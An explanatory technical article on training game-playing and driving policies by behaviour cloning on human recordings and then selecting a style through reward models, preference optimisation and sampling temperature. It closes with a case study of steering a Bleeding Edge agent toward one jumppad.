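# Selecting playstyles, driving styles and skill levels in agents pretrained on human demonstrations

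## Behaviour models trained on human gameplay and driving records

A behaviour model, or policy, takes in a situation and gives probabilities for the next action or for a whole future path. Researchers train policies for video games and cars on thousands of hours of recordings of people, so the policies learn a mix of careful, reckless, skilled and clumsy behaviour. A game designer or car maker usually wants something narrower, such as an opponent of a given strength or a car that overtakes early. Whether they can select that behaviour depends first on which behaviours the model learned, and in what proportions.

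### From recordings to a policy

The usual training method is behaviour cloning, which treats choosing an action as a prediction problem. The trainers split each recording into pairs of a situation s and the action a that the person took next. They then adjust the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of −log P_θ(a | s) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. This loss doesn't include game scores or traffic laws, so whatever the person did counts as the right answer. The resulting policy, before any further steering, is the pretrained model.

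Behaviour models for games usually take the picture on the screen as input. The agent in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) received ten images a second from a console game and returned settings for 12 buttons and two joysticks. The model in *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) takes a single frame and returns the next 16 gamepad actions.

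Driving models often take a numerical description of the road scene as input instead of pixels. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such models at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Their input consists of lane shapes, traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds. Their output is a sequence of motion tokens, each representing one of a fixed list of small displacements. The model generates these tokens one at a time, much as a language model generates words, until they cover the next 11 seconds.

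Other planners produce all the points of a path together. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page of August 2026, lists Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that turns camera video into a path of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. The part that generates the path is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps until a plausible path remains. In training, it learns to predict the noise added to real paths. Different starting numbers can produce different paths for the same scene.

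### A mixture of people

A mode is one of several distinct ways in which people act in the same situation. Papers in this field call a distribution with several modes "multimodal", a word that elsewhere means handling several kinds of sensor. A style is one of several consistent ways of acting that could all accomplish the task, so it links a person's choices across situations. For example, a driver who passes cyclists early probably also takes small gaps at roundabouts. Skill level is how well someone does the task, as measured by a chess rating, for example. Skill levels have an order, but styles need not, and two people can disagree about which style is better.

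Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the recorded driving as a weighted sum of styles:

P_data(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(x)

Here x is a path, Pᵢ is the distribution of paths that drivers of style i produce, and wᵢ is the share of the dataset that comes from that style. The weights are positive and add up to one. The same sum works for skill if Pᵢ is the distribution for players in one rating band.

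Each person's weight in the training data depends on their recorded hours, so a streamer with 500 hours online outweighs 500 players with half an hour each. Whoever assembles the dataset also sets these weights, sometimes unintentionally. Magne and colleagues began with 71,000 hours of video and found that a model trained on all of it went without pressing anything far too often. They then kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half of the time, which left 55 per cent of the data and reduced the share of idle play. Baniodeh and colleagues used only the driving of Waymo's own safety drivers, presumably a less varied group than the general public.

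A style's share of the whole dataset can differ a good deal from its share in one situation. By Bayes' rule the local weight is

wᵢ(s) = wᵢ Pᵢ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(s)

where Pᵢ(s) is how often drivers of style i get into situation s. Cautious drivers may supply half of all the hours and still be almost absent from the situation "two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed", because they do not go there. A model asked for cautious driving from that starting point has hardly any examples to draw on. The term for what is missing is coverage: whether the pretrained model gives a wanted behaviour enough probability, in each starting situation, for it to appear in samples.

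### One average path or several possible ones

Suppose a car is 10 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second. In the recordings, half of the drivers in this position slow down and stay directly behind the bicycle, travelling 20 metres in four seconds. The other half pass at 10 metres per second, and in that time they move 40 metres forward and 3 metres to the side.

A model that must predict a single path, and is trained to minimise squared distance from the recorded one, has the lowest error when it predicts the mean. After four seconds, the mean position is 30 metres further on and 1.5 metres out. The cyclist is also at 30 metres by then, so a car 1.8 metres wide would leave a gap of 30 centimetres to a rider 0.6 metres wide. No driver in the data did this, and it is worse than either of the things they did.

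A model of the whole distribution assigns a probability of one half each to waiting and passing, and each sample from it is a path that some driver might have taken. Its loss at this point cannot fall below log 2, because the scene contains no information about which kind of driver is at the wheel.

In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) compared model types on a toy claw machine, where the model chooses a point in a picture and wins if a toy lies there. A model trained on squared error can put the claw between two toys, and only diffusion reproduced the demonstrated choices accurately. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) found that a single-answer policy in a small navigation task lost the variety of routes and sometimes hit an obstacle. They also point out that representing several options matters only at junctions, because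 along most of the route there is one sensible thing to do and averaging does no harm.

Researchers disagree about how often averaging hurts in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared single-answer and generative policies on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both. The single-answer policies did about as well on most tasks and fell behind mainly where the robot needed high precision. In situations chosen for their ambiguity, such as pushing a T-shaped block from its axis of symmetry, the generative policy's samples formed one cluster. Replacing each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95 on that task, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on hanging up a tool.

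These results weaken the claim that robots need generative policies to succeed. They don't affect the arithmetic in the cyclist example, because the benchmarks count any route that finishes the task, so a policy that has kept only one route can still get full marks. They do suggest a problem for selection, which is that a model that can represent several modes may hold only one. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) gives an example from truck unloading. From the same starting state, ten samples from one policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten samples from another all went for the same grasp. An exact situation rarely occurs twice in a set of recordings, so each one comes with a single recorded action, and the model has to learn from similar situations that there was a choice.

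A model trained on human demonstrations can reproduce the mix of choices people make if its data includes enough people in nearly the same place. Jelley and colleagues trained an agent on thousands of recorded matches of a console game, and it headed for three different exits in proportions similar to those of the human players.

### Why the bad play stays in

A model that keeps both sensible choices also keeps the choices nobody wants. Its logarithmic loss would be infinite if it gave a recorded action zero probability, so training pushes some probability onto every recorded action. The average loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the data distribution, P_data. Any excess over that minimum is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution differs from the data's.

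If 5 per cent of drivers in the training data squeeze past a cyclist dangerously, a model minimises its loss by assigning that manoeuvre a probability of 5 per cent. A model that assigns it only 0.1 per cent drives better, but its average loss in that situation is about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) higher, and further training on the same data will raise the probability back towards 5 per cent. Over twenty such encounters, if the draws are independent, the model that matches the data has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one dangerous pass. Jelley and colleagues accordingly expect an agent cloned from general gameplay to pick up the habits of novices and malicious players too.

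Li and colleagues write that common behaviours dominate the output of generative driving models, which seldom produce the best path unless one samples exhaustively. They also write that behaviour cloning captures only average driving, which is true of cloning trained with a squared-error loss. If a style appears in 1 per cent of rollouts (runs of the policy from a starting situation), one needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 300 for a 95 per cent chance.

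### Errors that carry the policy out of its data

Behaviour cloning measures a policy's error in situations that people got into. Once the policy acts for itself, its actions affect which situations it encounters next. A car that steers slightly too far to the right gets a slightly unfamiliar view of the road, predicts a little worse from there, and drifts further. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift. For this reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, treats low error on recordings as necessary but insufficient evidence of driving ability. Open-loop tests compare predicted paths with a recording, while closed-loop tests let the model act and then continue from the situations its actions produce.

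For discrete choices, the gap between training error and error in use grows at most with the square of the length of the run, according to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert is simple and the system damps small disturbances by itself. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their coarse motion tokens lessen the problem.

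Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning avoids the explosion in error if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough. This is a point in favour of untidy human data, because a player who misses a jump and climbs back up records a recovery, which a flawless player never does. However, the theorem concerns one expert whose runs vary, and applying it to many different players is a guess.

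The older remedy is to deliberately collect data on situations missing from the demonstrations. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and trained again on the enlarged dataset. They tested the method on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used a variant for their game-playing model, Pixels2Play. A person watched the model play, took over when it got stuck, and handed control back once it was free. These corrections made up less than 1 per cent of their labelled data.

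Some of the shift came from image resizing. The same team found that their training code and their playing code shrank images with different functions. The results looked identical to the eye, but the difference contributed to the gap between test scores and live play. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the model that scored well on recordings but played badly until the team hid its own past actions from it. Players hold keys down for many frames, so a model can predict their actions very accurately by repeating the last key press, even though it plays poorly that way.

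### The size of present datasets

| Model | Human data | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen (2026) | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | Gamepad actions | 500 million |
| Pixels2Play, open version (2026) | Over 8,300 hours of 3D games | Keyboard and mouse actions | 150 million to 1.2 billion |
| Waymo's scaling study (2025) | 447,000 hours, 5.6 million miles | Motion tokens for eight road users | A range of sizes |
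| Alpamayo 2 Super (2026) | About 115,000 hours of camera video | Path of 64 points | 34 billion |

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reports that VPT, a 2022 Minecraft agent, used about 70,000 hours of web video for one game. NitroGen used fewer hours, but its videos are far more varied. They come from 818 video makers who display their controller inputs on screen, a habit that began among speedrunners and has spread to casual players. Magne and colleagues chose the videos to cover a range of skill levels.

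More data makes the imitation better. Yue, Salia and colleagues trained on between 6 and 100 per cent of some 7,000 hours and fitted the test loss of their largest model with

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of training frames, α is 0.234, D_c is 17, and L∞, the loss that would remain with unlimited data, is 1.111. Their loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which is 1 when the next key is certain and 2 for an even choice between two keys. A floor of 1.11 fits the remark about junctions: most frames leave little doubt about the next key, and on a few the players really do differ, or act on something the screen does not show. At Waymo, closed-loop results improved along with the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that the best driving model for a given computing budget is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and they think one reason may be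 that the rarer modes of driving take so much data to learn.

Scale brings the model closer to P_data, including its rare modes, but keeps each mode about as frequent as it is in the recordings. One response is to train without human data. *DriveZero* (2026) presents a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation and outscores the human driver on one benchmark, NAVSIM v1. However, such a planner has no human styles to choose from, and most driving systems still begin with human logs. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes the standard recipe as imitation on up to hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, followed by some form of further training. Before that further training, the model waits behind the cyclist half of the time and passes half of the time, and a few of the passes are dangerous. The developers then need to make the model produce the one behaviour they have chosen every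 time, without losing the competence it gained from learning the others.

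## What fine-tuning can and cannot change in a learned distribution

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model so that a chosen behaviour becomes common. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates rollouts, a reward function r(s, x) scores each rollout x from situation s, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, since the policy's competence comes from there. If π is the policy in training and π_ref the pretrained model, the quantity to maximise is

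E_{x∼π}[r(s, x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₓ π(x | s) log [π(x | s) / π_ref(x | s)]

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The number β is the price of change: how much reward the policy must gain for each nat by which it departs from the pretrained model.

### The optimum as a reweighting

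This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β Σₓ π(x | s) log [π(x | s) / (π_ref(x | s) exp(r(s, x)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the lower half of the fraction don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(s), gives a proper distribution:

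π*(x | s) = π_ref(x | s) exp(r(s, x)/β) / Z(s)

The objective then equals β log Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z(s) does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when π = π*, where the divergence is zero. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to imitating the target π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

Multiplying the pretrained model's probability of each behaviour by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results gives π*. Two behaviours with the same reward therefore keep their original probability ratio. Game-playing programs that search ahead can use the same formula, with a human-imitating anchor policy as π_ref.

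Suppose a car comes up behind a slow vehicle. The pretrained model follows it in 70 per cent of rollouts, overtakes late in 25 per cent and overtakes promptly in 5 per cent. The developers want prompt overtaking 90 per cent of the time and reward only prompt overtaking. The odds of prompt overtaking must rise from 1:19 to 9:1, a factor of 171, so the reward must be β ln 171, or about 5.1β. Following and late overtaking share the other 10 per cent in their old proportions. The divergence from the pretrained model is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.95), about 2.4 nats.

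Raising the rate of prompt overtaking to 99 per cent takes a reward of about 7.5β, and no finite reward raises it to 100. The divergence from the pretrained model is still at most ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which is its value for a policy that always overtakes promptly.

Partial credit weakens the selection considerably. If late overtaking earns half as much reward as prompt overtaking, the same reward of 5.1β produces only 68 per cent prompt overtaking, and late overtaking rises from 25 to 26 per cent.

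### From comparisons to a loss

It is hard to write down a formula for a well-judged overtake, so developers often learn the reward from preference comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the probability of an evaluator preferring rollout x₁ to rollout x₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(x₁ ≻ x₂ | s) = σ(r(s, x₁) − r(s, x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

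Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison, while a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73 per cent chance. Training a reward model minimises the average of −log σ(r(s, x_w) − r(s, x_l)) over the recorded comparisons, where x_w is the winner and x_l the loser.

β determines how far training exaggerates a preference. At β = 1, raising prompt overtaking from 5 to 90 per cent needs a reward gap of 5.1, which means that evaluators choose it in more than 99 per cent of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that value the same increase needs a gap of only 0.51, so training can raise prompt overtaking to 90 per cent even when evaluators choose it in just 63 per cent of comparisons.

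Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(s, x) = β log [π*(x | s) / π_ref(x | s)] + β log Z(s)

Both rollouts in a comparison start from the same situation, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, the term β log Z(s) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, leaves a loss that needs only the recorded pairs:

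L = −log σ(β log [π_θ(x_w | s) / π_ref(x_w | s)] − β log [π_θ(x_l | s) / π_ref(x_l | s)])

Each update raises the probability of the preferred example in a pair and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. A language model that Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weighting ended up repeating a single word.

The DPO loss depends on the probability of the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the evaluators prefer prompt overtaking to following and compare nothing else. A policy that follows 1 per cent of the time, overtakes promptly 4 per cent and overtakes late 95 per cent has a lower loss than the pretrained model, even though it overtakes promptly less often. The comparisons have to include late overtaking to rule this out.

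### What sampling temperature does

Developers can also change the mixture without any training, by changing the sampling temperature T:

π_T(x | s) = π(x | s)^(1/T) / Σ_y π(y | s)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, this squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The most common behaviour becomes more likely, whether or not it is the desired one, and prompt overtaking almost vanishes.

| Policy | Follows | Overtakes late | Overtakes promptly |
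|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Reward of 5.1β for prompt overtaking | 7.4% | 2.6% | 90% |
| The same, with half the reward for late overtaking | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Lowering the temperature is equivalent to rewarding each behaviour for being common. The policy at T = 0.5 is exactly the optimum for β = 1 and a reward of log π_ref(x | s). Raising the temperature makes prompt overtaking slightly more likely, but its probability cannot exceed a third at any temperature, and rare dangerous manoeuvres also become more likely. Low temperature is useful when the common choice is also a good one, as is often the case in chess.

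In the table, temperature acts on whole manoeuvres. A policy that generates a path in steps usually applies temperature to each step, so the real shift will differ somewhat from the table's.

### Behaviours the pretrained model lacks

Since π* multiplies the old probability by exp(r/β), a behaviour with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Neural networks seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is how rare the behaviour is. Making the agent always show a behaviour of probability p requires a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the old distribution. This grows slowly as p falls, from 6.9 nats for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 rollouts to 13.8 for one in a million. The number of rollouts needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once grows much faster, from 59 at 5 per cent to about 3,000 at one in 1,000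 and about 3 million at one in a million.

Training algorithms usually sample far fewer rollouts from any one situation. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples a small group from the same starting point and gives each rollout an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely. If every rollout in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify these groups as the reason plain reinforcement learning makes so little progress on the hardest problems. With eight rollouts per group, two thirds of the groups in the overtaking example contain no prompt overtake. If only one rollout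 in 1,000 included a prompt overtake, more than 99 per cent of the groups would contain none.

Uneven coverage further limits how common fine-tuning can make a behaviour. If the pretrained model overtakes promptly in 10 per cent of rollouts from half of the starting positions and never from the rest, its average is 5 per cent, as before. But reweighting can now raise that average to at most 50 per cent, however large the reward. Something similar happened in the console game that Jelley and colleagues used, where only 1 per cent of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right-hand exit began at the right-hand starting points.

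*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) treats this as a problem to solve in pretraining. It introduces a measure of how well the cloned policy covers the demonstrator's actions, and proves that, in some cases, fine-tuning cannot match the demonstrator without adequate coverage. Where coverage is positive but small, fine-tuning may need many rollouts.

### Where real training departs from the formula

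The exact optimum, π*, gives some probability to every action that has nonzero probability under the pretrained model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few modes. The guarantee assumes that training can set each probability independently, but a neural network computes all of them from shared parameters and may be unable to represent π*. In that case, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β favours collapse, because even a slight advantage in reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the pretrained model.

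The KL penalty does little to protect rare modes. KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over what the new policy does, so a mode that has disappeared no longer contributes to the sum. Dropping prompt overtaking and leaving the rest in proportion gives a divergence of −ln 0.95, about 0.05 nats, and dropping all overtaking gives 0.36 nats. KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over what the pretrained model does and is infinite in both cases. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences while training language models and found that raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), while KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly and stayed large. The paper attributes this to modes that training had discarded.

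Without the KL penalty, maximising average reward does not require a policy to keep two equally good behaviours. Suppose two kinds of prompt overtake earn the same reward, but one occurs 4 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. For a simple policy with one adjustable score per behaviour, the gradient for each score is π(x)(r(x) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. The more common overtake's score therefore rises four times as fast, and the gap between the two widens, whereas the exact optimum with the penalty would keep the ratio at four to one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to this objective and treats the KL term as only counteracting it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that diversity keeps falling without a KL term, and that the term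 preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

Developers sometimes leave out the penalty and limit the change in another way. Jelley and colleagues tried the penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because training only the last layer of the network already limited the change.

Supervised fine-tuning, which clones a small set of chosen examples, has side effects too. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a traffic model on the best of its own rollouts also made the rollouts ranked worst more likely. The paper suggests that this happened because good and bad rollouts came from the same distribution. Training on comparisons instead, with a loss closely related to DPO's, made the good rollouts more likely and the bad ones less likely. With too few comparisons, however, the model drifted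 away from its starting point and its simulated traffic became less realistic.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an argument that supervised fine-tuning destroys more of the original behaviour than reinforcement learning does. Cloning new examples forces the model to cover them, which can pull probability away from its old modes. Reinforcement learning works on what the model already produces, so it can shift one mode towards higher reward without changing the others. Which method preserves more presumably depends on whether the behaviours to be preserved occur in the same situations as the rewarded one. In the overtaking example they do, so every percentage point added to prompt overtaking has to come from following or late overtaking.

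### Does reinforcement learning add new behaviour?

If fine-tuning only reweights a pretrained model's existing behaviors, the pretrained model would eventually do by chance anything the fine-tuned model can do. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models that solve math problems, because a program can check the answers. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If fine-tuning only reweights, the pretrained model's pass@k should catch up with the fine-tuned model's as k grows.

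Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the pretrained models solved more when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the team read the pretrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, 24 of the problems had at least one sound solution.

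*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that raising the trained model's temperature narrows this gap but does not close it. It also warns that a better pass@k score does not prove that training preserved everything the starting model could do.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices behind the trained model's improvement. They let a pretrained model write solutions to competition problems and substituted the trained model's next token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. The success rate rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, against 19.3 per cent for the trained model. Forcing every answer to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised it to 13.2 per cent. They also sharpened the pretrained model by sampling from the fourth power of its distribution over whole answers,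 equivalent to a temperature of 0.25. On these problems, this did no better than taking the most likely token at each step. Training had made the model prefer, at a few positions, tokens that the pretrained model ranked second or lower, which lowering the temperature cannot do.

The best evidence that fine-tuning can produce new behaviour comes from an artificial task where researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on single-step rules for rewriting strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time takes more tokens than that. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after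 reinforcement learning it solved some of them with 16 attempts at each. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. A language model with 4 billion parameters behaved similarly when simplifying logic circuits, and in seven of nine cases it correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

A behaviour that never appears in 1,024 attempts may still have a small probability, and training can raise that probability quickly if the behaviour consists of many steps. A manoeuvre of ten steps, each with a 30 per cent chance given the ones before, appears in about one in 170,000 rollouts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the manoeuvre appears in 35 per cent of rollouts. It would look like a new behaviour to someone watching whole rollouts, although training only tripled the probability of each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*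 (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning builds solutions the pretrained model lacked by improving the sub-steps it could already do. Abdulsalam and colleagues also describe their model as assembling existing ingredients. When they reduced the number of connected chains of simplifying steps in the pretraining data, while keeping the steps themselves about as frequent, the combined steps no longer emerged as they had before.

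Training before reinforcement learning also affects the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the distribution. Cai and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then added three rounds of training on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, before resuming reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models.

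*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the two camps have studied models with different starting conditions. If a model's samples already include complete successes, training makes them more frequent. If the model can do each part of a task but seldom combines them, training may teach the combination, provided that the model sometimes succeeds by chance. If the model can't do one of the parts, it first needs examples of that part.

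Qu tested this by separately teaching three small language models two operations on strings of digits. All three could do both operations almost perfectly, but none solved a single held-out problem that combined them. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero, while the third, Gemma, rose to 48 per cent. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and rewarding those few successes was enough to improve it. Training one of the other two models on 100 worked examples of combinations raised its success rate to 6 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45 per cent.

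These experiments use puzzles with checkable answers, so applying their results to styles of play or driving is an inference. By Qu's criterion, prompt overtaking at 5 per cent is an easy case, because ordinary sampling already produces complete examples to reward. If the model never overtakes promptly from a given starting position, developers would probably have to add demonstrations before a reward could have any effect.

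## Choosing one route in a console game with a learned reward

Jelley and colleagues at Microsoft Research in Cambridge tried to make a pretrained agent always take one of three routes that human players use. They picked this decision because a program could score it, which let them measure how each stage of training changed the mix of routes. The stages were the same ones developers use for chatbots, namely pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

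### Three ways off an island

The game, Bleeding Edge, is a 2020 Xbox One release in which two teams of four fight each other and each player picks one of thirteen characters. On the map in the study, each team starts on a small launch island, where each player appears at one of four nearby points. The player then crosses the island to one of three jumppads, ramps that throw the character onto the main island. Each jumppad leads to a different part of the main island, so the best choice depends on where the opponents are.

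Even an ideal player needs about 10 seconds to reach a pad. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached one, so reinforcement learning from scratch would have had no successes to reward.

The agent learned from 71,940 recordings of individual players in 8,788 matches, totaling 9,875 hours. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 103 million parameters. Its input is the last 32 images, or about three seconds of play, because the player controls the camera and a single image often misses something that was visible a moment earlier. It treats the two joysticks as four axes, each with 11 positions. The team dropped every step at which the player did nothing, a stricter version of the filter that Magne and colleagues applied to idle play.

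In 1,000 test runs the pretrained agent reached a pad 56 per cent of the time, and like the human players it favoured the middle one. Jelley and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings cover all thirteen characters, many with altered outfits, while the test used only Ninja. The agent also began each test run with no earlier images, whereas the recordings had given it images of the player's arrival on the island and the play before that.

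### Fine-tuning on 300 chosen runs

The team then cloned 300 successful runs by Ninja, 100 to each pad, cutting each recording when the character reached the pad. Training took less than an hour. The agent now reached a pad in 89 per cent of runs, split fairly evenly among the three, as expected from the balanced examples. This stage was meant to produce competent runs for someone to compare, since a judge learns little from watching an agent wander about the launch island.

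To find out what pretraining contributed, Jelley and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on only the 300 example runs. It failed to reach any pad about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the pretrained agent. Although the examples were split equally among the pads, fewer than 10 per cent of its runs ended at the left pad, compared with more than 30 per cent for the pretrained agent. Networks of 4 million and 25 million parameters, also trained from scratch, failed much more often.

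When the pretrained agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned around and went back. The agent trained only on the 300 chosen runs kept pushing into the wall, because moving forward was the most common action in its data. Those runs all go straight to a pad, so none contains a recovery from a miss. Jelley and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it fits the theoretical case for training on untidy data.

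### A reward model built from the agent

The team then ran the fine-tuned agent another 2,400 times, using 1,000 rollouts to train the reward model and 1,400 to test it. They ranked the rollouts with a rule instead of asking people to compare them. Rollouts that reached the preferred pad ranked highest, followed by those that reached another pad, then those that reached none. Within each group, shorter rollouts ranked higher.

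A ranking of M rollouts contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 rollouts give 499,500 comparisons. The team also trained reward models on smaller subsets to estimate how much work a human judge would have to do. A judge who ranked 15 rollouts would give 105 comparisons.

The reward model fits these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. It processes each rollout with the fine-tuned agent's transformer, keeping the weights fixed, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret video from scratch. The transformer outputs 1,024 numbers for each step. A small trainable network compresses these to three, and another turns the results for 100 steps into a single score. The agent has to work out where it is and where it is heading to choose its actions, so the transformer's outputs presumably contain much of the information a judge would use.

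With about 100 comparisons, this reward model agreed with the rule on more than 90 per cent of the test pairs, and with the full set it agreed on about 100 per cent. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label 100 comparisons in under an hour.

Comparisons don't determine the overall scale of the scores, and training tends to push the scores of the best and worst rollouts to extremes. The team countered this with a penalty on large weights. They also rescaled the finished model's output so that the lowest-scoring training rollout received 0 and the highest received 1, a step they call crucial but often overlooked. Without it, the size of each later update to the agent would depend on whatever scale the reward model happened to learn.

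A baseline reward model used fixed random combinations of pixels instead of the agent's representations. It was less accurate at every number of comparisons, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. With more data, its accuracy generally improved for the left pad but fell to about 20 per cent for the right pad, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Jelley and colleagues suggest that the random version learned to reward the wrong features of the runs. Of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad, 84 per cent began at the same point, at the bottom left of the island. A reward model could therefore have learned to give high scores to short runs from that point, whichever pad they reached. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the test rollouts came from the same agent and had the same imbalance. A model that used only starting point and length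 should still have done better than chance on them.

When nearly all the examples of a preferred behaviour share an irrelevant feature, the comparisons contain little evidence about whether the judge liked the behaviour or the feature. With the same labels, the reward model built on the agent's representations distinguished the behaviour from the feature much better.

### Reinforcing whole rollouts

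For the reinforcement learning stage, Jelley and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays one episode, the reward model gives the whole rollout τ a score r̂(τ), and the update reduces the loss

L(θ) = −r̂(τ) Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …)

where oₜ is the image at step t and aₜ is the action the agent took. Apart from the factor r̂(τ), this is the behaviour cloning loss. The agent in effect clones its own rollouts, giving high-scoring ones more weight. Every action in a rollout gets the same weight, including a pointless turn on the way to the correct pad. Over many rollouts the effect of such turns should largely cancel, because they occur in bad runs as well as good ones.

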